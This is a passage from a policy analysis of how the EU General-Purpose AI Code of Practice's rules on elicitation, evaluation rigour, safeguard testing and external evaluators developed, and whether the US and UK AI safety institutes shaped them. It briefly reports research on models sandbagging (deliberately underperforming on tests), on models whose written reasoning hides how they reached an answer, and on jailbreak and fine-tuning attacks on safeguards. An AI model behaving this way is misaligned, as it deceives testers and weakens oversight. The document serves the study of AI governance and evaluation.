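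The four-fold figure therefore passes the tests of wording and timing, and no institute document is a plausible alternative to Anthropic's policy as its source. The drafters don't cite the policy, but they had met the companies in a workshop three weeks before the first draft was published. In the second draft, they changed the example to "every two- to four-fold increase", a range from OpenAI's figure to Anthropic's. This may be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if the drafters were drawing on company policies.

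In the third draft, the drafters kept the range as one example among several. Companies could also set milestones by stage of development, such as before giving a model internet access, or by the model's performance on tests. The drafters said they wanted the code to keep up with technical change. They also dropped a requirement, present since the first draft, to repeat evaluations at least every six months after release.

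Measure 1.2 of the final text lets companies choose the trigger points for "lighter-touch" evaluations instead of setting a compute interval. These points may depend on time, training compute, the number of users or the tools a model can reach. Companies must also complete a full risk assessment before releasing a model. The six-month period returned in Measure 7.6 as a deadline for updating the report on a company's most capable models, with exceptions for models that have not changed or that the company will surpass within a month. A company can still test at every four-fold increase in compute, but it must now justify that interval in its safety framework.

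## Drawing out a model's full abilities

A model's test score depends partly on how hard the testers try to get a good result out of it. Researchers call this work elicitation. Suppose testers want to know whether a model could break into a company's server. They hide a secret code on a practice server and count an attempt as a success if the model finds the code.

If the testers let the model reply only in text, it can describe an attack but not carry one out, so it scores zero. If they give it a terminal, which lets it type commands into a computer, it could find the code in one attempt out of ten, but its safety training makes it refuse half the time, which leaves a success rate of 5%. A real attacker would keep trying. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in twelve is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. The testers can raise the chance of success further by fine-tuning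 the model (training it a little more) so that it stops refusing. They can also improve the scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it keep notes, use tools and recover from mistakes.

| Set-up | Success per attempt | At least one success in twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0% | 0% |
| Terminal | 5% | 46% |
| Terminal, no refusals | 10% | 72% |
| Terminal, no refusals, better scaffolding | 20% | 93% |

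These figures are invented, but gains of this kind are real. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) found that most of the techniques it surveyed improved benchmark results by more than a five-fold increase in training compute would have. A company that tested only the setup in the first row of the table would conclude that its model was harmless, even though the released model could do harm once someone gave it a terminal. Testing with retries can also overstate a danger, because retries only help an attacker who can tell which attempt worked. A hacker can tell at once, but someone following a model's instructions for growing a pathogen might not be able to.

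Better tools may not help if the model is sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform poorly unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good examples often restored the ability without the password. Testers therefore have a reason to fine-tune even a model that looks weak.

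### What Appendix 3.2 requires

Appendix 3.2 of the final code, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, requires "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Companies must minimise the risk of under-elicitation, where testing fails to bring out everything a model can do, and the risk that the model deceives its testers, for example by sandbagging. The drafters' examples of suitable techniques include fine-tuning, prompt engineering (wording instructions carefully), scaffolding, tools and changing how much computation a model uses while answering.

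The appendix also requires a company to at least match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario it is testing. If the likely attackers are criminals who can write good scaffolding, the testers need scaffolding that is at least as good. The company must also at least match the model's expected use, for instance by giving it the tools it will have in a product. Expected use includes products the company is planning or considering, as well as ways others already use similar models, if the company knows of them and can't rule out the same use of its own model.

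These conditions apply to full risk assessments, such as the one before release. Lighter tests at other points in a model's life don't have to meet them, so a quick check during training can still use only text.

### How the wording changed

The first draft, which the European Commission published in November 2024, called for "best-in-class" elicitation. It already named fine-tuning, prompt engineering and scaffolding, along with compute and engineering budgets. Under a neighbouring sub-measure, companies were to test a model both in a system like those people would use and in one that revealed its "maximum potential to pose systemic risks". The code therefore covered expected use from the start, but the first draft did not yet mention sandbagging or the abilities of attackers.

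The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* added both five weeks later. Elicitation had to "match the realistic elicitation capabilities of potential misuse actors", and companies were to strive for methods that made sandbagging less likely. The list of techniques now included disabling safeguards and testing helpful-only models, which lack the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Testers also needed enough computation for long runs and repeats, and enough staff to check the results for software bugs or refusals that had lowered the score.

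The second draft also set an unusual target for elicitation: for the most severe risks, companies were to put roughly as much effort into it as into their leading research projects outside safety. The drafters proposed to measure this effort in engineering hours, with a target of 75% of the hours spent on the largest non-safety project, or 33% for lower tiers of risk. A company that had spent 40,000 hours on its largest project would have needed 30,000 hours of elicitation for the highest tiers and 13,200 for the lower ones. The comparison makes some sense, because if a company works much harder on its products than on its tests, its customers may get more out of the model than its testers did. But the drafters left it unclear whether to count the hours for each evaluation or for all of them together.

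The third draft, which the European Commission published in March 2025, no longer included the target. The drafters explained that it did not suit many companies' size and structure, and that counting hours "would not be sufficient either". They also removed the wider duty to match the effort spent on other research, so the final code has no measure of how much work a company should put into elicitation.

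The third draft was more ambiguous about weak attackers. It required companies to draw out the upper limit of a model's abilities but also to match what misusers could realistically do, and the drafters pointed out that some misusers could not draw out a model's full abilities. A company could have read this as permission to test less thoroughly when the likely attacker was an amateur. That reading is much harder under the final wording, which requires companies to "at least" match the misusers and to meet the state-of-the-art standard whoever the attacker is.

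The rule on expected use became looser. In the second draft, companies that did not build their own products had to make their licensees test the model in a realistic system. The third draft asked instead for best efforts to get the relevant information from licensees and other businesses. In the final text, a company that plans no products of its own only has to consider the uses of similar models that it knows about.

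In their notes on these changes, the drafters wrongly describe one duty as new in the third draft, though the second draft contained it in similar words. The duty is to tighten security when elicitation makes a model more dangerous, as fine-tuning it for hacking would. The notes are therefore not fully reliable even as a record of what changed, which is another reason not to infer much from the fact that they don't mention the institutes.

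### The US institute's guidance

The U.S. AI Safety Institute had addressed the same problem four months before the code's first draft. Its *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), also known as NIST AI 800-1, is draft guidance for companies on keeping people from deliberately using their models to cause harm. It advises developers to find out what a threat actor could do with a model's weights and other tools by testing systems that are "reasonably optimized for performance on the evaluation task". If a threat actor could put in more effort than the testers did, it advises developers to account explicitly for the resulting uncertainty.

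The guidance on red teams is similar. Developers should compare a red team's expertise, resources and time with those of a relevant threat actor. If the red team has less, developers can give it more access or split a hard task into parts. They should also find the lowest level of access at which the team succeeds, from ordinary use over the internet up to possession of the model's code and weights.

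Both the institute and the code's drafters worried that testers would be weaker than attackers. The institute listed accurately imitating attackers among the main difficulties in measuring misuse, since an attacker may have rare expertise or be willing to spend longer on the task. It expected that some gap might remain and asked developers to allow for it when interpreting results, while the drafters told companies to close it. A drafter working from the institute's guidance would have had to turn advice about interpreting a weak test into a duty to run a strong one. That change is easy to make, but it leaves little shared wording as evidence of influence.

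The second draft of the code is closer to the guidance on safety margins. Companies had to leave a margin for "potential under-elicitation, potential improvements after deployment, and general uncertainty". The institute had suggested a margin that reflected how threat actors might learn to misuse or augment a model after its release, with a larger margin for less certain risks. That suggestion and the institute's advice on the gap in effort cover all three of the drafters' reasons. But Anthropic had included a safety buffer in its testing policy in September 2023, so the drafters could also have found the general idea there.

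The institute released its revised guidance on 15 January 2025 (NIST, 2025), almost four weeks after the code's second draft. The new version, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (U.S. AI Safety Institute, 2025), says developers should "maximize model performance" by adjusting prompts, improving scaffolding or fine-tuning. The code's list of techniques is very similar, but its drafters had named all three in November. The institute also added a suggestion to test models without safeguards, which the code's second draft had covered in December. If either text influenced the other on these points, the code influenced the guidance, but more probably both groups were describing what good testers already did.

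The January guidance could still have affected the third draft. In it, the institute kept its advice about the gap between testers' and attackers' effort, and extended it to cover resources. But the drafters barely changed their clause on misuse actors between December and March, so there is no sign that they used the revision in that clause.

The institute's recommendations on measuring capabilities also don't discuss sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose. The guidance deals with people who misuse models, whereas the code also covers loss of control, where the model's own behaviour is the danger.

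### What the UK institute had published

The UK institute was using many of the code's techniques before the first draft. Its February 2024 plans included agent evaluations, which need tools and scaffolding to work. In May 2024 it released Inspect, free software for running evaluations, with built-in support for prompt engineering and tool use. On 5 November, nine days before the first draft, it announced a bounty programme for new evaluations and agent scaffolding.

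By the second draft, the British and American institutes had also published results from their two joint tests, in which they let models use software tools. They released the report on OpenAI's o1 only a day before the draft, so the drafters could not have made much use of it unless they had seen it privately beforehand.

The earlier publications came out early enough that they could have influenced all three drafts. However, they mostly share techniques with the code, and testers at companies and research groups used the same techniques. The more distinctive part of the code's provision is its standard for how much elicitation is enough. A document from before December 2024 in which the UK institute told testers to match the abilities of likely attackers would be much better evidence of influence than the institute's use of scaffolding.

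The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* came too late for the code's drafters to borrow from it, but its language is close to theirs. The institute wants to test models "at the upper limit of their abilities", and the third draft had called for companies to elicit "the upper limit" of a model's capabilities. The institute also wants to uncover "the full range" of what people can use a model to achieve, and the final code's definition of elicitation refers to "the full range" of a model's capabilities. These are ordinary phrases, and the similarity is better evidence of parallel development, in which people working on the same problem settled on similar language.

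### METR, the companies and academic research

METR (2024) published an example testing protocol on 15 March 2024, eight months before the code's first draft. METR wrote it for risks from AI systems that act autonomously, but said its guidelines on elicitation could help with any evaluation that depends on a model's capabilities. The guidelines distinguish real failures from spurious ones, which testers could fix without making the model more capable, such as a refusal or a fault in a tool. The second draft's instruction to look for bugs and refusals has the same purpose, and is closer to METR's advice than to anything in the US guidance on measuring capabilities.

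The final code also defines elicitation as work that helps with "an accurate measurement" of a model's abilities. METR had described its guidelines as a way to ensure "an accurate measurement of model capability". This overlap adds little evidence that METR was a source, because any tester might have chosen these words and they appear in the code only in 2025. METR also called its material an early working draft that it expected to contain mistakes, so it would have been awkward to cite in the code, even if the drafters could have learned from it.

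The companies' safety policies are at least as close to the code as the institutes' work is. In its Preparedness Framework of December 2023, OpenAI planned to test for the worst known case by evaluating both base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, and versions fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse with no safeguards in place. The instruction in the code's first draft to reveal a model's maximum potential for risk reflects the same reasoning, and the second draft explicitly lists base models. Google DeepMind wrote in its framework of May 2024 that it was working to give its evaluators state-of-the-art elicitation techniques so that they would not underestimate its models. That is very nearly the code's main requirement, although the drafters could also have taken "state of the art" from the AI Act.

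The code's treatment of attackers most closely matches Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company revised in October 2024, a month before the code's first draft. The revision required Anthropic's researchers to show that they could not get sufficiently useful results from a model on dangerous tasks, even with enough resources to judge what realistic attackers could achieve. They also had to test models without the safety training that might hide an ability, and to consider what an attacker could gain from scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting. The code's second draft combines the same elements and also uses the word "realistic".

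| Date | Text | What it says about attackers |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | US guidance, first version | Optimise the system reasonably and account for any gap in effort |
| October 2024 | Anthropic's policy | Use enough resources to judge what realistic attackers could do |
| November 2024 | Code, first draft | No comparison with attackers |
| December 2024 | Code, second draft | Match what potential misusers could realistically elicit |
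| January 2025 | US guidance, second version | Maximise performance and account for any gap in effort or resources |
| March 2025 | Code, third draft | Same as in December, with a note that some misusers are less able |
| July 2025 | Code, final text | At least match the relevant misusers |

The drafters' attention to sandbagging probably came from research. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al., June 2024) showed that prompts could make leading models do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while still doing well on general ones. On 5 December, Apollo Research reported that several models from Anthropic and OpenAI sometimes did worse on an arithmetic test after reading that a high score would lead developers to remove the ability. The drafters added sandbagging to the code in the second draft, two weeks later. Apollo had worked with the UK institute on its 2023 demonstrations, but it made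 these results public itself.

Anthropic's policy is the closest match to the code on attackers, but the similarity isn't distinctive enough to show that the drafters copied it. The RAND levels in the code's security rules are also based on a comparison with attackers, and the drafters could easily have applied the same thinking to evaluations. Anthropic might also have learned from the US guidance, which came out three months before Anthropic revised its policy. In that case the US institute would have influenced the code indirectly, but the guidance and the policy share too little wording to show it.

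The main evidence that the US institute influenced the code is its July 2024 guidance, which has the right date and a similar concern with attackers. But the code doesn't cite the guidance or share any unusual wording with it, and at least one company's text is a closer match. The engineering-hours target is unusual enough that it would have been the best clue to a source, but the US guidance compares testers with attackers and never with a company's other projects. Parallel development is the simpler explanation. The case for the UK institute is weaker still, because before December 2024 it shared only common techniques with the code.

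### What companies report

The Future of Life Institute's *EU AI Code of Practice Safety and Security* compares what eight companies disclosed about elicitation for their 2025 models with the requirements of Appendix 3.2. It lists methods for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but the entry for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is "Not Mentioned".

Anthropic's disclosures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 are the most specific. The company used helpful-only versions and tools in its tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and rewrote its prompts after studying the model's failures. On long virology questions, it reported results over five attempts. OpenAI gave GPT-5 twelve attempts at hacking challenges, as in the practice server example. It also said it had used helpful-only versions, scaffolding and special prompts where relevant, but it didn't say which evaluations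 used them, so readers can't check whether it tested the most dangerous abilities most thoroughly.

Google DeepMind allowed Gemini 2.5 Pro between 10 and 50 attempts in its cybersecurity tests. For AI research tasks, it reported either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours. Both come to about 32 hours, so the testers could compare many short attempts with fewer long ones. The Future of Life Institute's entry for the company doesn't mention helpful-only versions, and none of the three entries lists a method specifically for detecting sandbagging.

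These findings cover what companies disclose, and a company can describe many techniques but apply them badly. A company that discloses nothing has not necessarily breached the code, because signatories report their methods to the AI Office and need not publish all the details. Of the five companies with no entry, only xAI has signed the safety chapter. It released Grok 4 in July 2025, early enough for the transitional period to cover that model until August 2027.

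## Standards for sound results and for testing safeguards

A company can draw out everything a model can do and still misjudge the danger if its test is too small or badly designed. Appendix 3.1 of the final code therefore requires evaluations with "high scientific and technical rigour", meaning internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The code's glossary, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces with the rest of the chapter, defines all three.

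Internal validity means that a result is accurate for the setting in which the testers obtained it. Suppose a company has decided to add stricter safeguards if its model can solve 25% of a certain kind of hacking task. Its testers choose 50 of these tasks at random, and the model solves 10, or 20%. The margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level is about 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 50), or 11 percentage points. The model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 31%, so the company can't tell whether the model has reached the 25% threshold. If the testers use 800 tasks, sixteen times as many, and the model again solves 20%, the margin falls to a quarter of its earlier size, just under 3 points, and the whole range lies below 25%.

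The glossary's list of ways to show internal validity starts with large samples and also mentions statistical power, the chance that a test will detect a real difference. If a new model's true success rate is 30% and the old model's is 20%, testers who give each model 50 tasks will find a statistically significant difference only about one time in five. Other items guard against errors that a larger sample would not fix. Companies can keep test questions out of the training data, repeat a test under varied conditions, and read the full record of what the model did instead of looking only at its score. If people grade the answers, companies can report how often the graders agree.

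External validity is the extent to which a result applies outside the test. Even 800 hacking tasks may reveal little about real attacks if nobody is defending the practice servers. The glossary suggests that companies document how varied the test setting is and how it differs from the real one. Reproducibility means other people can get consistent results using the same data, code and conditions. A company can show this by having an outsider repeat the evaluation, or by securely giving the AI Office what it would need to repeat it.

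### From one phrase to four qualities

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* called for "high scientific rigour" but did not define it. It also called for qualified outsiders to validate key results, especially on the most severe risks, and for companies to state the uncertainty in any results they shared. But a company could not have worked out from the draft whether, for example, 50 tasks were enough for an evaluation.

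The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives a full definition with four qualities instead of three. The fourth is portability, meaning that other researchers and engineers can easily run an evaluation themselves. The drafters suggested building evaluations on open-source standards and making them work with as many different models as possible. They also proposed numerical targets for the evaluations that a company uses as evidence in its report on a model.

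| What the evaluations should have | Target in the second draft |
|---|---|
| High internal and external validity | 75% |
| A successful reproduction, for the highest tier of risk | 50% |
| Full portability | 25% for larger companies, none for small ones |
| A statement of uncertainty | 100% |

Percentages like these are easy to game. Suppose 12 of a company's 20 evaluations are valid (60%), and the 8 weak ones are its tests on biological weapons. If the company adds 12 simple but valid tests on another subject, 24 of its 32 evaluations are valid, and it meets the 75% target without improving any of the weak tests.

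The drafters dropped the targets for this reason in the third draft from the European Commission. They also dropped portability, because the rules on reproducibility and on sharing tools already covered it. The final text kept these changes. Companies could not have gamed one of the targets by adding easy tests, since it called for a statement of uncertainty every time. Its substance survived as a reporting duty that required companies to document the uncertainty in their results and the limits of their methods.

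Before July, the drafters also dropped the third draft's benchmark for results reported to the AI Office, which compared a company's work with a paper accepted at a major machine learning conference. The comparison no longer appears in Appendix 3.1 or the glossary, and peer review remains only as one way to show reproducibility. They removed a suggestion that independent third parties hold secret test questions for the highest levels of risk.

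A more unusual addition allows companies to support a result with the model's written reasoning, provided that the reasoning is legible and represents the model's "inner workings". Anthropic published a reason for this condition in April 2025, a month after the third draft. Its researchers put hints into test questions and found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about 25% of the time. Testers who trusted the written reasoning would often have misunderstood how the model reached its answer. The condition may have come from this work or from the wider discussion around it.

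### Whether the vocabulary reveals a source

The second draft's definition answered requests from participants, as the drafters said in their notes, but the drafters had invited those requests. In the first draft, they asked how to put rigour into practice, and the European Commission then asked participants for their opinion on each measure and sub-measure in its *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024). The requests explain why the second draft contains a definition, but not why the definition has these four parts.

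Most of the vocabulary in the code's standards for sound results is too old and too common to show whether the institutes influenced them. The psychologist Donald Campbell introduced the distinction between internal and external validity in 1957, and social science students still learn it. Statistical significance, random seeds and confounding variables are common terms among people who run experiments. Even if the UK institute had used all of these terms before December 2024, the code's drafters could have taken them from general scientific usage.

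The second draft defines reproducibility as the ability to obtain consistent results "using the same input data, computational methods, code, and evaluation conditions". *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science*, a 2019 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, had defined it as obtaining consistent results using the same input data, computational steps, methods, code and conditions of analysis. The order and most of the words are the same, so the drafters almost certainly took the definition from the report or from someone who had repeated it. The report has nothing to do with the US institute, which was founded four years later.

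The grouping of the four qualities is even better evidence. On 21 November 2024, a week after the first draft, Paskov, Berglund, Smith and colleagues posted *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, which proposed an EU body to set standards for evaluating general-purpose models. They argued that such evaluations should have internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability. The second draft lists the same four qualities in the same order. Each term is ordinary, but portability is an unusual addition to the other three, and two groups are unlikely to have chosen the same set independently within a month.

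The drafters don't cite this paper, and the similarity doesn't show who borrowed from whom. The drafters could have read it before 19 December, or its authors could have sent them the idea while the survey was open, until 28 November. The authors might also have heard the four terms from people involved in the drafting. In either case, the wording points to a small group of researchers who were writing about the AI Act's evaluation rules, and no publication by the UK or US institute matches it nearly as closely. General scientific vocabulary can reveal a source only through an unusual combination of terms or a long run of shared wording.

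Academic work also shows why the drafters would have thought a definition necessary. Anka Reuel, one of the code's vice-chairs, was the lead author of *BetterBench*, posted on 20 November 2024. *BetterBench* assessed 24 AI benchmarks against 46 good practices and found that most did not report statistical significance or make their results easy to replicate. Both faults correspond to items in the second draft's definition. At least one person in the drafting group was therefore working on the problem while the code was being drafted, although Reuel belonged to the working group on governance and the evaluation rules fell under risk assessment.

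Companies were also working on statistical standards for evaluations. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, published two weeks before the first draft, Evan Miller of Anthropic recommended that testers report standard errors and calculate in advance how many questions they need. Miller also warned that related questions, such as several about the same passage of text, provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. The second draft's references to sample size and power could have come from this paper, from *BetterBench* or from basic statistics.

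### What the institutes had to offer on rigour

The UK institute's strongest claim to have influenced these standards rests on Inspect, its free testing tool. A tester who writes an evaluation in Inspect can run it on models from different companies with little extra work. Inspect also records each run for the tester to read and can report an estimate of statistical error beside the score. It therefore supports portability, reproducibility and the "detailed inspection of trajectories" that the drafters wanted, and the institute released it seven months before the second draft.

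Older tools had some of the same advantages. EleutherAI, a research group, had offered a common framework for testing language models for several years, and Stanford University released another, HELM, in 2022. Rishi Bommasani, one of HELM's lead authors, became a vice-chair of the code's group on transparency and copyright. The drafters could have had any of these tools in mind when they mentioned open-source evaluation standards.

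Still, the drafters didn't name Inspect. It would have been a natural example because, unlike most of the institutes' publications, it was a finished product that a company could adopt immediately. They may have left it out to avoid endorsing one tool, but the omission weakens the case that they wrote the portability rule around it.

The institute's writing on method is harder to connect to the code. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which UK AISI published before it was renamed in February 2025, discusses how to design "robust, impactful testing frameworks", but nearly everyone in the field shared that goal. The institute's statistical framework, HiBayES, appeared in May 2025, five months after the code's list of statistical checks. METR's March 2024 advice on spotting spurious failures already relied on reading the records of evaluation runs.

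The closest American text is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, not a document from the US institute. Under it, organisations should demonstrate that a system is "valid and reliable" and document how far their results apply beyond the conditions in which they developed it, which is the idea behind external validity. The code's drafters cited the framework for company governance but not for evaluation, where they used terms from experimental science instead of NIST's.

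Later American guidance is moving in the same direction as the code. In January 2026 CAISI released NIST AI 800-2, draft guidance on automated benchmark tests, and in February NIST followed with AI 800-3, a report on statistical models for evaluation. AI 800-3 separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its likely accuracy on the wider class of similar questions. This distinction matters to anyone trying to meet Appendix 3.1. Both sides are applying standard statistics to the same kind of test, which is enough to explain the overlap without any contact between Brussels and Washington.

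### Testing safeguards under attack

In an elicitation test, testers often switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it can do. Appendix 3.3 covers tests in which they instead leave the safeguards on and try to defeat them. It names two forms of attack: jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that the model answers despite its safety training, and fine-tuning attacks, which use further training to remove the model's tendency to refuse.

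The more a company relies on a safeguard, the more thoroughly it must test that safeguard. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens hardly matters if the model couldn't help anyone make one even with its safeguards off, but if the model could help, the company's whole argument for releasing it may rest on that filter. The company must take into account how far its safeguards work as planned, how far anyone has got around, deactivated or subverted them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change.

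In early 2025, the UK institute published advice on the same subject, *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. It summarises a five-step process for companies that want to show that their safeguards prevent misuse. A company first states what its safeguards must achieve and against whom, such as stopping criminals from using the model for cyberattacks. It then lists the safeguards it plans to use, which may limit what the model will do, limit who can access it, or keep the other protections working over time.

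The third step is to gather evidence, such as the results of red-teaming or automated attacks. The institute wanted outsiders to collect this evidence or to assess what the company had collected. Next, the company plans regular reassessments, because attackers keep finding new jailbreaks. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim it made at the start. The full paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, came with a template of questions for companies to answer, and the institute hoped both would "drive standardisation".

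| Appendix 3.3 | Earlier drafts of the code | UK principles |
|---|---|---|
| Whether safeguards work as planned | First draft: report how effective they are | Evidence that they meet the stated requirements |
| Whether anyone has got around, deactivated or subverted them | Third draft: describe conditions in which they could fail | Red-teaming and automated attacks |
| Whether their effectiveness will change | First draft: keep checking that they are adequate. Third draft: allow for uncertainty about future efficacy | Regular reassessment |

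The principles came out early enough to have influenced the code. The institute published them under its old name, so they appeared before 14 February 2025. That gave the drafters at least three and a half weeks to use them in the third draft and about five months to use them in the final text.

The third draft's measures contain no single provision like Appendix 3.3. The drafters told companies to consider the "effectiveness and robustness" of their safeguards when analysing risk, and to explain in their safety frameworks how they would judge whether those safeguards were good enough. They also asked companies to compare a model's risk with and without safeguards where appropriate. They combined these three considerations into a rule about evaluations only in the final text, after the UK principles came out, as one would expect if the principles had prompted the change.

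But the drafters had most of the ideas before the institute published. In November 2024, they already required companies to assess how effective their safeguards were and report the results. They also wanted companies to keep checking whether their safeguards were still adequate for each level of risk, and gave advances in elicitation as one reason they might not be. This is close to the third consideration in the final appendix. That consideration therefore can't have come from the institute's principles, though they might explain why the drafters later gave it more prominence.

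AISI had already tested the safeguards of leading models as well as their capabilities. In May 2024 it reported that all the models it tested were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks. This result gave the drafters a good reason to require safeguard tests. The AI Act gave them another, because it requires adversarial testing to identify and reduce risks, and a company that attacks its model for that purpose will also test its safeguards.

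Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is again a serious alternative to the institutes as the source of these rules. In the October 2024 revision, Anthropic promised to use red-teaming before releasing a sufficiently dangerous model to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get consistent help from it. The company also promised to show that it could find and fix new jailbreaks quickly enough to prevent a catastrophe. These promises cover most of Appendix 3.3, and Anthropic made them before the first draft of the code. The US institute's January 2025 misuse guidance, which suggests testing models without safeguards, covers only part of the subject.

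The code and the UK principles also differ in scope. The institute wrote about people who misuse a model. The code's phrase "deactivated, or subverted" is broad enough to cover a model that undermines its own safeguards, which matters for the risk of losing control. The drafters ask for a forecast of how probable it is that a safeguard will weaken, while the institute recommends repeated tests on a schedule. The institute's process also begins with a written statement of what the safeguards must achieve, which Appendix 3.3 does not require. A drafter adapting the principles would have had good reason to keep that step, because "work as planned" has no fixed meaning without it.

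The companies may be a common source for both texts. UK AISI consulted AI developers and other organisations while writing its principles, and the code's drafters met developers in workshops during the same months. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a follow-up from UK AISI under its new name, set out an example safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The code's third draft had already required something similar in a company's report on its model, which had to give "a clear chain of reasoning" for why the risk was acceptable and the conditions under which that reasoning would fail.

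Appendix 3.3 is more likely to reflect British influence than Appendix 3.1, because the UK institute published a detailed document on testing safeguards shortly before the drafters gave the subject a separate rule. But the two texts share no unusual wording, and the drafters published no notes with the final text explaining the change. The drafters' own earlier drafts and Anthropic's policy explain the content about as well as the institute's document does, so parallel development is the simpler explanation. Finding a comment from the institute on the third draft that asked for a separate rule on safeguards would change that judgement.

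## When outside evaluators are required, and whether governments count

A company could meet the code's standards for rigour, elicitation and safeguard tests using only its own staff. But Appendix 3.5 of the final text, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, also requires independent external evaluators to test the model for each systemic risk. A company is exempt only if its model is about as safe as one already accepted, or if the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to appoint one.

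The institutes' influence should be easiest to see in this rule, because testing other people's models before release was central to their work. The drafters wrote governments into the rule in December 2024 but had removed them by March 2025.

### How the final rule works

An evaluator needs expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and adequate information security. It must agree to protect any commercial secrets it needs to see, and must not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management. None of these conditions excludes a public body or requires an evaluator to be based in the EU.

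Suppose a company released a large model in March 2025 and now plans a cheaper one with extra training on computer code. The older model can serve as a "safe reference model" because it came out before the EU's code, the company knows it thoroughly, and there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The new model is "similarly safe" for a given risk if it meets three conditions. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the harm to happen. The new model must score no higher than the old one on quick benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The company must also know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

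| Benchmark (invented scores) | Older model | New model | Outside evaluators needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | 74 | 71 | Counts towards every risk |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 42 | 40 | No |
| Loss of control | 31 | 31 | No |
| Cyber offence | 36 | 48 | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | 55 | 53 | No |

If the new model passes the other two tests, the company needs outside evaluators only for cyber offence. If the model had scored 80 on general ability, the company would probably have needed them for all four risks, because the code disregards only minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. The exemption therefore suits smaller or cheaper versions of existing models, and a company's new flagship will seldom qualify.

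The company now has to search early for a cyber evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. If it can't appoint anyone qualified, it may still release the model, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Suppose its full cyber tests give a result of 53 and its limit is 60. With the company's usual safety margin of 5 points, the total is 58 and the model passes. If the company doubles the margin because no outsider has tested the model, the total is 63, and it must add safeguards before release. The code lets the company decide the size of this adjustment.

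In the Model Report it sends to the AI Office for each model, the company must also justify any exemption, or explain why it chose a particular evaluator and include any available report. If the older model later stops qualifying as a safe reference, the company has six months to find another one or do the work it skipped.

### How governments entered the drafts and left them

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* asked for "sufficient independent expert testing" before release, "such as by the AI Office and appropriate third-party evaluators". It listed no exemptions, but it asked participants when outside testing would be unnecessary and who would count as an appropriate evaluator in such an immature industry. The Decoder, a technology news site, covered the draft under a heading that said the AI Office was to test these models.

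The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* required a company to use outside assessors for a risk in only two situations. The first was when the company couldn't show that its model was no more dangerous than models already on the EU market. The second was when it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself, for example because the assessment required sensitive national security information.

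The draft allowed the AI Office or other qualified assessors, "including government bodies", to do this work. The drafters noted that the text opened the possibility of mutual recognition of results "across international government bodies and external assessors", and that assessors did not have to be based in the EU. If the British or American institute had already tested a company's model, the company could probably have offered those results to the AI Office.

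| Draft | When outsiders must test before release | Public bodies named as possible evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| First | Always, to a "sufficient" degree | AI Office |
| Second | If the company can't show that its model adds no risk, or lacks expertise or information | AI Office and government bodies |
| Third | Unless the model is similarly safe or safely derived from another, or the company finds no assessor | None |
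| Final | Unless the model is similarly safe, or the company can't appoint an evaluator | None |

The European Commission's third draft dropped the wording about governments. Measure II.11.1 of that draft doesn't mention government bodies, national security or mutual recognition. Companies could still choose an assessor "recognised by the AI Office", but the drafters removed that option too before July, so there is no official list on which the UK or US institute could appear.

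The drafters explained only one of these deletions. Participants had objected to naming the AI Office as a possible evaluator, and the drafters replied that they had never meant to require the Office's involvement before release. Companies could choose any assessor who met the criteria. The phrase "government bodies" was in the same sentence as the AI Office, so the drafters may have removed it only because they were rewriting that sentence.

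The national security example probably disappeared because the rule was restructured. The example illustrated the condition about missing expertise, which the third draft dropped when it made outside assessment the default for every identified risk. Under the second draft, a company that could not see the relevant secrets needed an outside assessor even if its model was no more dangerous than its rivals' models. Dropping the condition removed this requirement, which covered the one case in which a government might have been the only possible evaluator.

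Mutual recognition had appeared only in the drafters' notes, which they rewrote for each draft. Removing it had little legal effect, because the final text still doesn't require evaluators to be European or private.

Politics might also have played a part. In February 2025, a month before the third draft, the American vice-president, JD Vance, attacked European technology regulation at a summit in Paris. But the drafters' notes don't mention foreign governments as a concern, and wanting to exclude them would not explain why the drafters also removed the EU's own AI Office as an evaluator.

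The drafters also narrowed the role of outside evaluators. In the first draft, independent experts might also review a company's evidence and its safety framework. The third draft required outside "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations". The final appendix requires only the evaluations, so outsiders test the model and the company alone decides what the results mean for its overall risk. This brought the code closer to the practice of the institutes, which tested models and left release decisions to the companies. A simpler explanation for the change is that the drafters were trimming a duty companies disliked.

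### The dispute over a mandate

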